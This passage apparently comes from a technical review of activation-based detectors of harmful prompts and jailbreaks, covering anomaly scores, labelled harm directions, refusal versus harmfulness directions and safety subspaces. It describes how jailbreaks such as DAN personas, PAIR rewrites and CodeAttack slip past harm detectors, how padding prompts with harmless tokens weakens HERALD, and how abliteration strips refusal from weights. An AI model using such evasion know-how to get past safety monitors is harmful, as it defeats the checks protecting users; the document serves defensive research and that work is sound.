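| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 0.942 | 101° | 75° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 109° | 75° |

These AUROCs are high for a method with no harmful training data, but the detector still raises many false alarms. The reported precision implies that it flagged 7 to 13% of ordinary prompts when it caught 90% of harmful ones. A stricter threshold would miss many more harmful prompts. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, harmful angles average 2.3 benign standard deviations from the benign mean and vary very little. If benign angles followed the fitted Gaussian, a 1% false-positive rate would put the threshold at 2.6 standard deviations, and the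 detector would catch only about 2% of harmful prompts.

Harmful prompts have larger angles than benign ones in Qwen3.5 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer treats this as an unexplained difference between the families, perhaps due to their training data or architecture. A simpler explanation may be that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and replacing c with −c changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. Reversing the sign for the Qwen2.5 instruct model gives 79° for benign prompts and 105° for harmful ones, close to the 67° and 103° of the Qwen3.5 chat model. Whatever the cause, the score works for both families because it treats deviations above and below the benign angles alike.

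LatentBiopsy fit the direction without harmful prompts but used them to choose the layer. For each model, Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same harmful prompts used for testing. This was layer 20 of 24 in five models and layer 10 in the Qwen2.5 abliterated model. The choice probably inflated the results only slightly, since AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across each model's layers and never fell below 0.88.

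Punctuation is a more serious concern. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, but the paper does not describe normalising the punctuation. LatentBiopsy reads only the last token, so it may often have compared the activation of a full stop with that of a word.

Several results fit this explanation. The angles for harmful prompts had a standard deviation of only 2 to 3°, compared with 10 to 16° for benign prompts. LatentBiopsy also perfectly separated AdvBench (AUROC 1.000) from XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, which should have been harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary instructions are. Removing the refusal direction changed AUROC by at most 0.005. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal, but the removal would also leave a difference in punctuation intact.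 Llorente-Saguer does suspect that the tight cluster comes from a narrow sentence template shared by the AdvBench prompts.

In a later comparison, Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation, pooled activations over all tokens, and found that every benign-only score had an AUROC below 0.78.

### Attacks of a kind not seen before

The case for anomaly detection is stronger when the attack is new. A classifier trained on known jailbreaks may not generalize to a new one, whereas measuring distance from benign activations requires no examples of the attack. *Robust PCA with FastHCS* (2014) similarly sets the cut-offs for both distances by assuming that the regular data are normally distributed, without assuming anything about the outliers.

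Jailbreak wrappers also tend to be more unusual than the requests inside them, and *Revisiting JBShield* describes a detector that relies on this. It detects the form of an attack, so it treats ordinary prompts as normal even when they are harmful, and flags any prompt at a large Mahalanobis distance from them. The distances of one set of optimised attack prompts were well separated from those of ordinary prompts, and the detector also worked on other types of jailbreak.

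Qian, Cui and colleagues studied new attacks directly in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026). They used eleven attack methods and four chat models, and held out one method at a time as the unseen source. Their detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of attack prompts for signs that no known method explains it.

1. Project the activations onto up to 32 principal components, computed from all known sources together.
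2. Measure the new prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from each known source, using that source's own mean and a shrunken covariance.
3. Convert each distance into a p-value, roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far away.
4. Average −log p over the last ten prompts for each source, and keep the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best.
5. Raise an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

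If 4 of a source's 99 calibration prompts lie at least as far away as the new prompt, then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05 and −log p is about 3. For prompts that come from the source, −log p averages about 1. The threshold was close to 2.4.

Qian and colleagues tried four different numbers of principal components on streams that switched to a new source, with 40 prompts from each source. In the table, a false alarm is an alarm on a stream that switched between known sources.

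| Principal components | Unseen sources detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.353 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 0.417 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 0.467 | 0.035 |
| 64 | 0.465 | 0.036 |

Keeping only 8 components may discard information that separates new attacks from old ones, but the evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap (0.251 to 0.522 for 8 components and 0.352 to 0.623 for 32). In LatentBiopsy, by contrast, adding components lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06.

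The detection rates are percentages of streams, not prompts. Even with 32 components, more than half of the streams had no proper alarm after 40 consecutive prompts from a new source. Among streams with 500 prompts from the new source, a detector that accumulated evidence over the whole history caught 64.8%, compared with 45.8% for Persist-3.

Success depended almost entirely on how closely the new method resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the new method's margin over the threshold, measured against its nearest known source. Qian and colleagues also prove that Persist-3 can't recognise a new source that differs from a known one only in directions the projection discards. Persist-3 computes no orthogonal distance, so it misses such a source for the same reason that the score distance misses point B.

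The "normal" data in this study are known attacks, not benign prompts. Harmless prompts might also lie far from every known attack, and the streams contained none, so the study did not test whether Persist-3 could tell a new attack from harmless traffic. Persist-3 is better suited to supplementing a filter that judges individual prompts. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B, the filter Prompt Guard 2 stopped 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 and sending every prompt after an alarm for stricter review raised this to 37.4%, assuming the review prevents the harmful answer. This required reviewing another 12.1% of the prompts in those streams.

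### Where jailbreak families lie

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they did not all occupy one region of activation space, which makes the task harder for a detector trained on attacks. The families included role-play personas, ciphers, requests in other languages and optimised strings of characters. For each prompt, Dang and colleagues took the update that the twelfth layer adds to the residual stream, averaged it over up to eight steps of the answer, and reduced it to three dimensions with PCA. The families differed in location and spread, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those from XSTest. Plots made with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, looked similar.

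A detector fitted to benign data suits attack families that are spread out, because it doesn't have to learn a separate region for each one. However, some attacks overlap with benign prompts, and a boundary loose enough to accept the benign prompts in a shared region would also accept the attacks there. The vectors also come from the model's answers, so a filter that must act before the model responds could not use them.

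Dang and colleagues treat the PCA plots as qualitative and do not claim that they measure separability in the original space. The plots are still better evidence for the spread than for the overlap, because projection can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. Families that lie apart in three dimensions therefore also lie apart in the full space. Families that overlap with benign prompts in the plot may separate from them along another direction, but benign data alone isn't enough to identify it.

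## Learning a harm direction from labelled examples

A defender with labelled examples of harmful and benign prompts can look for a direction that separates the two groups, even if benign prompts barely vary along it. Researchers calculate this direction in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat variation within each group.

### Four ways to calculate the direction

The simplest method scales the difference between the group means, Δ, to unit length, u = Δ/‖Δ‖, and scores a prompt by u·h. It ignores how much each group varies in each direction. Suppose both groups have variance 100 along x and 1 along y, and Δ = (5, 2). Then u points mostly along x, where the prompts vary most. The group means are 5.4 apart along u, but each group has a standard deviation of 9.3 in that direction, so for Gaussian data the AUROC is only 0.66.

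Fisher's linear discriminant takes the spread into account. It picks the direction w that maximises

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance within each group. The solution is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, up to its length. In the example w = (0.05, 2), which points almost entirely along y, and the AUROC rises to 0.93.

Fisher's discriminant is the same as whitening the data and then taking the difference of means. Whitening turns h into Σ^(−1/2)h and Δ into Σ^(−1/2)Δ, and their dot product is Fisher's score, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹h. SPECTRE needs a robust estimate of the benign covariance, but a defender with labels can use the covariance of the whole mixture, at least when both groups have the same Σ. The mixture covariance is then Σ plus a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, and the added term changes the length of Σ⁻¹Δ but not its direction.

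Estimating Σ from a few hundred prompts is still difficult. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compared several estimates in a detector that combines directions from every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, scaled from 0 to 100) was 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, 61.3 with the unregularised covariance and 85.8 with plain mean differences. Fisher's method therefore scored half a point higher than mean differences with shrinkage, but about 25 points lower without regularisation. Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage especially for small samples, but a fixed amount of regularisation did better in their test with 100 training examples (81.7 against 79.6).

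A third method, which Zou and colleagues popularised in 2023 as representation engineering, uses pairs of contrasting prompts. It takes the difference dᵢ between the two activations for each pair, then finds the unit vector u that maximises Σ(u·dᵢ)². The average of dᵢdᵢᵀ equals ΔΔᵀ plus the covariance of the differences, where Δ is the mean difference, so u lies close to Δ only if most pairs differ in the same way. Otherwise u points along whatever else varies most between them. Ordinary PCA would subtract Δ, so the method must leave the differences uncentred or give them random signs. The sign of u is arbitrary, so the defender needs the labels again to tell which direction along u is harmful.

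The fourth method optimises the AUROC directly. Because AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs, it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Llorente-Saguer replaces the count with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and maximises

U(w) = (1/n₊n₋) Σᵢⱼ σ(w·(hᵢ − hⱼ))

over all harmful prompts i and benign prompts j. A pair in which the harmful prompt scores 2 higher contributes 0.88, and one in which it scores 1 lower contributes 0.27. The search starts from the mean difference and takes up to 300 gradient steps, rescaling w to length one after each.

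If the gaps between scores are small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so U(w) is close to 1/2 + w·Δ/4, which the mean difference maximises. If the gaps are large, U(w) approaches the true AUROC, and the pairs that are hardest to rank have the most influence. The optimised direction therefore depends on the scale of the activations, although the paper describes the optimisation as scale-invariant. Across 12 models, the angle between the optimised direction and the mean difference ranged from 1° to 25°.

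### Results from 100 examples per class

Llorente-Saguer tested these directions in April 2026 on four families of small models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an abliterated one. Llorente-Saguer fitted the directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set contained 670 harmful prompts, including 300 from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were not used for fitting, and 750 benign prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. Each prompt was represented by the largest value of each activation coordinate over all its tokens.

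| Score | Labels needed for fitting | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed AUROC | Harmful and benign | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference of means | Harmful and benign | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle from a fitted direction | Harmful and benign | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| Main benign component, or angle from the benign mean | Benign only | Below 0.78 in every model | Below 0.05 in every model |

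The first two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in the share of harmful prompts they catch at a 1% false positive rate. The mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100. The mean difference also worked in Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The choice of layer mattered little in three of the model families. But in Qwen2.5, the AUROC of both projection scores fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while that of the angle-based score stayed above 0.95. An angle does not depend on the length of an activation, so differences in length may have dominated the projection scores in those layers.

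The averages partly reflect how similar the test prompts were to the fitting prompts. With Alpaca as the benign set, the optimised direction caught 87% of new AdvBench prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but 60% of HarmBench and 65% of JailbreakBench prompts.

### Why the main benign component misses harm

The difference between the harmful and benign means is at an angle of 82° to the leading principal component of benign prompts. The cosine of that angle is 0.14, so only 14% of the distance between the means lies along this component. Benign prompts also vary most along it, which makes such a small gap hard to see.

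Suppose ‖Δ‖ = 5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 5 along the benign component and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The means are only 0.7 apart along the benign component, or 0.14 standard deviations, so projecting onto it gives an AUROC of 0.54. Projecting onto Δ gives an AUROC above 0.99.

The benign component did a little better than this, with a mean AUROC of 0.665, but a random direction averaged 0.64. Both figures are inflated, because Llorente-Saguer reversed any scores that ranked the test prompts in the wrong order. The success of random directions suggests that the harmful and benign prompts differed in many ways. Prompt length could be one of them, because the maximum over many tokens tends to be higher than the maximum over a few.

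Benign-only scores sometimes separated harmful prompts well from one set of benign prompts but poorly from another. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, the angle from the benign mean separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.970, but AdvBench from Alpaca with only 0.625. A high AUROC for such a score may therefore reflect the choice of benign test prompts more than harm.

### The full stop at the end of the prompt

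Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt before fitting anything, because every AdvBench prompt ended with it and, by the paper's count, only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts did. That difference alone separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99.

This casts doubt on earlier results that compared these collections without removing the punctuation. One example is Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy, published a month earlier, which reported much higher AUROCs than any benign-only score in the April study. The different test sets do not explain the drop, because it also appears on AdvBench and Alpaca alone, where the AUROC for the Qwen3.5 chat model was 0.950 in March and 0.581 along the main benign component in April.

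Besides punctuation, the April study differs from LatentBiopsy in its scoring formula and in taking the maximum over all tokens rather than reading the last one. Isolating the effect of the full stop would require running LatentBiopsy on the same prompts with and without it. Labelled directions do not depend on the full stop. When fitted to the last token of stripped prompts, they still averaged 0.972 on the four instruction-tuned models.

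The difference in punctuation could affect other studies to different degrees. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) also took harmful prompts from AdvBench, among other sources, and benign ones from Alpaca. But it used activations at the tokens that a chat template adds after the user's instruction, which are the same for every prompt, and it chose the direction by its effect on the model's answers. Attention could still carry information about a full stop to those tokens, but removing a direction for punctuation would hardly stop a model from refusing. One of the Alpaca instructions printed in the paper ends in a full stop, so the April count may not hold for every copy of the collection, though a detector could exploit the difference whichever group has the full stops.

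### How the reading position changes the direction

For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of reading the activations, each with its own optimised direction.

| Activation | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over tokens, prompt alone | 0.984 | 0.813 |
| Last token, prompt alone | 0.972 | 0.693 |
| Last token, prompt in chat template | 0.993 | 0.908 |

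The chat template probably helps because the model begins its answer right after the template's last token. In chat-formatted prompts, the direction fitted at this token was about 73° from the direction fitted to the maximum over tokens. Each direction still worked on the other kind of activation, with mean AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.983.

The two directions are much more closely aligned than random directions typically are, although Llorente-Saguer calls them near-orthogonal. They are 73° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.29, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Scoring prompts along a direction that captures 29% of the gap between the groups can also rank them well if each group varies little along that direction.

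To test how much of the signal lies along a single direction, Llorente-Saguer also projected the mean difference u out of every activation, replacing h with h − (u·h)u, and then optimised a new direction on what was left. The mean AUROC fell to 0.598 with the maximum over tokens and to 0.780 with the last token of the chat template, although for Llama the paper reports both 0.813 and 0.601 for what appears to be the same last-token test.

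Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction, but the procedure itself causes part of the drop. Projecting out the mean difference makes the two group means identical in the fitting data, so no new direction can use a gap between them. Suppose two independent coordinates each have variance 1 and a gap of 3 between harmful and benign prompts. Either coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the mean difference, (3, 3), leaves only the direction (1, −1), along which the groups have the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5. The result would look like a single direction even though there were two separate signals.

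A variant of the test avoids this problem by removing the last-token direction from activations max-pooled over tokens. This changed the AUROC of the refitted directions by at most 0.02, so a detector that uses max-pooling does not need the last-token direction.

### Transfer from base to instruction-tuned models

A defender may want to reuse a direction after further training has changed the model. Llorente-Saguer fitted mean-difference directions in each base model and applied them to its instruction-tuned version.

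| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC, base direction (own direction) | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction (own direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (0.975) | 0.597 (0.643) |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (0.987) | 0.815 (0.821) |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (0.988) | 0.754 (0.827) |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 (0.979) | 0.175 (0.751) |

Gemma-3 is the exception. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 in the tuned model, but at 1% FPR it detected fewer than one in five harmful prompts. A new direction fitted to the tuned model restored performance, so the signal was still present but its direction had changed. The cause is unknown. Abliteration had less effect. Directions from Gemma's tuned model detected 69% of harmful prompts in the abliterated model, close to the 71% detected by the abliterated model's own direction.

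### Comparison with dedicated safety classifiers

Llorente-Saguer ran four existing detectors on the same test set. Three of them, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, are separate language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to classify prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fourth, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation falls into a harmful or a harmless cluster.

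| Detector | AUROC, all prompts | TPR at 1% FPR, all prompts | TPR, HarmBench against Alpaca | TPR, HarmBench against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.769 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.310 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.869 |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.845 | 0.305 |

Two of the dedicated classifiers were clearly better than the optimised direction. It beat ShieldGemma overall, but mostly because ShieldGemma did badly on XSTest. When the benign prompts came from Alpaca, ShieldGemma caught far more of the HarmBench prompts.

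XSTest should be the harder benign set because its safe prompts resemble harmful ones. It was harder for the other four detectors, but easier for the optimised direction. That direction may partly separate prompts by their form, since many XSTest prompts are questions, while most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are commands. If so, it would be worse at detecting harmful questions.

The main advantage of a direction is speed. Using one adds about 4 milliseconds when a model is already processing the prompt, whereas the dedicated classifiers take a separate 50 to 90 milliseconds.

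The ranking may also change for jailbreaks, which this test set mostly lacked. Zhao and colleagues tested detection of harmful requests rewritten with persuasion techniques. Latent Guard, using activations from a Qwen2 model, reached 75% accuracy on these requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts could reflect whether the request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. A detector based on refusal would miss any jailbreak that suppresses refusal.

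Arditi and colleagues started this line of work by computing the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and each template token after the instruction. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the direction that best controlled refusal. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. These results show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it represents harm. The direction may not cover every refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

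Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at two token positions, using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by whether the model refused at the last token of the chat template, where accepted harmful requests lay among accepted harmless ones.

They also steered the model while asking it whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the second result does not show that the model still represented the prompt as harmless, because a direction that promotes refusals may also promote the word "No".

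Llorente-Saguer found that abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, changed the AUROC of the harm direction by at most 0.007, though the text of the paper gives a limit of 0.003. In Qwen2.5, the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.834 to 0.718, but the confidence intervals overlap. An outside detector can therefore still get a useful signal from a model that no longer refuses.

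How separate the directions are depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless ones. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and close to orthogonal at layer 27. At layer 27, three kinds of successful jailbreak looked different:

- DAN, which asks the model to play a persona, left the harmfulness score high but suppressed refusal.
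- PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both and resembled benign prompts.

A detector that measures harmfulness from the prompt would probably catch the first and miss the other two. PAIR is also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the refusal direction determines whether a model refuses, because its attacks succeeded while that direction was active.

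Chua and colleagues then examined the model's first 32 response tokens, using new directions computed from answers. DAN and PAIR looked like ordinary harmful requests, and CodeAttack also moved away from the benign prompts, but less far. This comparison used the response token at which each category's signal peaked, so it overstates how distinct the categories would look to a detector without knowing that token in advance. A detector that reads responses also can't stop an attack until the model has started to answer.

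They used these findings to train models so that harmful prompts activate both directions. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and p_ref the cosine with the refusal direction at the template token. The training penalty for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which is zero once both cosines reach a margin m. A similar penalty applies to responses. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also rewards explicit refusals of harmful prompts, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

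### What scores across layers add

Most detectors choose one layer, but a harm score can change as a prompt passes through the network. Mohammad and Bayazıt built a detector called HERALD from these changes:

1. Fit a Fisher direction in every layer, using the last token of labelled prompts.
2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine between its activation and the direction in each layer. This gives 32 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.
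3. Summarise the sequence with seven features: its final value, its mean, its total rise, how sharply it bends, how often it increases, the first layer at which it passes a threshold, and the value there.
4. Classify these features with a network of 288 parameters.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines for harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers and then rose steadily, while those for benign prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. The table gives average F1 over eight test sets.

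| Information used | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer's cosine only | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 79.9 |

Using every layer scored 0.8 points higher than using the best single layer. The gain was larger on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where using all layers of OLMo2-7B scored 98.4 and using only the final layer scored 96.3. Random directions did surprisingly well, and fitting the directions added only about nine points.

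The sequence for jailbreaks may rise through the layers because the network needs several layers to work out what the user is asking for. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that it rises because the intent of a jailbreak becomes clear gradually, but the sequence doesn't follow the order of the text, and the last token can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer onwards.

Attackers can also exploit HERALD's reliance on the last token. Appending 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts reduced F1 on Llama from 86.3 to 81.5. When HERALD used only the highest cosine across layers, F1 fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8.

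Neither using one layer nor using all of them worked well for less explicit harm. On ToxicChat, a set of toxic conversations, HERALD scored 74.6 with its best model, compared with 78.9 for the best dedicated classifier, which the paper does not name. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they used Fisher's discriminant to choose one layer and trained a linear classifier on it. On the same scale, F1 exceeded 90 for prompts about finance and law, but reached only the low to mid-70s for implicit hate speech. They fitted a separate direction for each domain, so their results do not show that one direction covers every kind of harm.

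## How many dimensions harmfulness occupies, and whether they are separate

A network might represent a request for help with fraud along one direction and a request for a racist joke along another. A detector would then need several directions to cover every kind of harm. Developers hope to find a subspace that represents harm and little else, because they could remove or protect it without side effects.

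### Fifty-five probes and one shared direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes, one for each kind of harm in a collection of harmful questions, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe scores an activation h as w·h plus a constant, so its weight vector w is a direction. Each probe learned to tell the tokens of 10 harmful prompts from those of 10 Alpaca prompts. Accuracy averaged 90% on held-out data from the same collections, but 65% on HarmBench and a set of school maths problems.

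To count dimensions, Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors as the rows of a matrix and applied SVD. The effective rank K is the number of directions needed to reach a share τ of the total squared singular values:

K = smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

At τ = 0.95, K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. The probes for Qwen2-7B also reached rank 1, but at lower values of τ.

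This result depends on not subtracting the average probe first. The probes shared one small set of benign prompts, so each w includes whatever distinguishes those prompts from the harmful collection as a whole. Suppose each probe is the sum of a common part with squared length 0.95 and an individual part with squared length 0.05, which is at right angles to the common part and to every other individual part. The top singular direction then holds just over 95% of the total, so K = 1. Subtracting the average probe leaves only the individual parts, spread evenly over 54 dimensions, and K rises to 52. An effective rank of 1 therefore means that the probes are very similar (about 18° apart in this example), but it does not measure how many dimensions the differences between kinds of harm occupy.

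Those differences may be mostly noise. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes and compared the clusters with the broader categories in the data set. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The 55 probes probably learned much the same distinction, and part of that distinction may be the difference between two data sets.

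Directions for refusal are more varied. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between its 11 refusal directions. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the same formula would give K = 10. Some of the 11 directions concern requests that are vague or beyond the model's abilities, rather than harmful. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B and found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones with distinct meanings. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an angle of 75° between the directions for harmful and self-referential requests in Gemma-2-9B.

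### What removing the directions did

Shah and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the activations in five layers. In a second version they removed only the dominant direction, the top singular vector of the stacked probes. They measured safety as the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts, and utility as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Removed | Llama, safe answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, safe answers | Qwen, MMLU |
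|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

A two-point change in safety is two answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. Llama's MMLU score fell by four points in one version and rose by five in the other, so there is no clear loss of utility either. Steering along the dominant direction, which pushes activations away from harm, had a much larger effect on Llama's safety.

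Removal may have had so little effect because it left most of the information in place. After removing each probe's direction, Shah and colleagues trained a second probe for the same kind of harm. The second probes were nearly as good, with an average accuracy of 87% instead of 90% and an average AUROC of 0.96 instead of 0.97. The harmful and benign prompts therefore differ along at least two directions, even though the first set of probes has an effective rank of 1. Llorente-Saguer saw a much larger drop in a similar test, but that test removed the mean-difference direction, which erases the gap between the group means.

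Some features take far more than two directions to erase. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a test on a parity task, in which a small language model has to track whether a count is odd or even. In Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries, the researchers removed about 140 directions on average to lower a probe's accuracy from 98% to 54%. Across all their tests at this scale, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before they reached the limit of 256 directions.

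### Testing for a safety subspace in the weights

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026) argues that no subspace is specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They began with the alignment update, the change in weights between a base model and its aligned version. If safety has its own subspace, the top singular vectors of this update are natural candidates for spanning it.

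They fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should preserve most of the increase in harmfulness but little of the gain in maths. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's scores, with the aligned model as 0% and the fully fine-tuned model as 100%.

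| Directions kept | Gain in maths | Increase in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of the alignment update | 47% | 54% |
| Random directions, same number | 35% | 30% |

Maths ability and harmfulness also rose together when Ponkshe and colleagues varied the number of directions they kept. Compared with random directions, the alignment directions added 24 percentage points to harmfulness and only 12 to maths, which suggests that they are weakly specific to harm. These figures are rough because the paper gives scores to two decimal places and the full gain in maths was as small as 0.07.

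The researchers also tried the reverse, fine-tuning models on a mixture of maths and harmful data and then removing the candidate subspace from the weight change. Harmfulness and maths ability fell at similar rates, so the filter could not remove one without the other. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores and refusals of benign prompts barely changed, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

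The top directions of the alignment update might simply be the wrong candidates. To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates using a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each of two matrices, take the fewest leading singular vectors that hold a share η of the total squared singular values, the same rule that defines effective rank. If U₁ and U₂ contain these k₁ and k₂ vectors as columns, then

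overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 1/2. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions. If both act through a safety subspace, the subspaces of their updates should overlap strongly, since reversing an update leaves its subspace unchanged. But the largest overlap was between the harmful and maths updates. Both came from short training runs on the same model, while the alignment update came from the developer's own training, which might explain the result. This difference does not explain why, in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the maths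 update overlapped most with the safety update.

Other studies of weights report more favorable results. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a 20-dimensional correction restored the safety of models fine-tuned on harmful data without reducing their utility. This is compatible with the results above, because a few directions can be enough to restore safety even if useful skills also depend on them. *LSSF* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the main safety components are independent of general capabilities, based on evidence that adding them to a model did little damage. Removing them would be a stronger test.

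### Overlapping activations that one direction can separate

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three data sets through the models: MATH (competition maths problems), BeaverTails (harmful prompts) and ToxiGen (statements collected to study toxic language). For each data set, they stacked the activations at the last generated token into a matrix. Every pair of data sets overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the maths problems.

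The paper concludes that safety alignment is "not linearly separable". Many detectors separate harmful from benign prompts with a single direction, and both results can hold for the same data, although they seem contradictory.

Suppose harmful and benign activations both have variance 100 along three shared directions. Along a fourth direction, their means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.3 (variance 0.09). The activations don't vary along any other direction.

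- **Overlap:** In each group, the three shared directions hold 300/300.09 = 99.97% of the variance. At η = 0.99, the leading subspace of both groups consists of exactly these three directions, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1.
- **Separation:** A threshold halfway between the means along the fourth direction is 1 away from each, or 3.3 standard deviations. For Gaussian data, it misclassifies about 4 activations in 10,000, and the AUROC is above 0.99999.

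The overlap is at its maximum, yet one direction separates the groups almost perfectly. Raising η to include the fourth direction would not reveal the difference, because both groups' subspaces would include it. A subspace describes the directions in which a group varies, but not where the group lies along them.

Even a simple classifier should be able to tell the competition maths data set from the toxic statements data set by topic alone, so a high overlap between them cannot mean they are inseparable.

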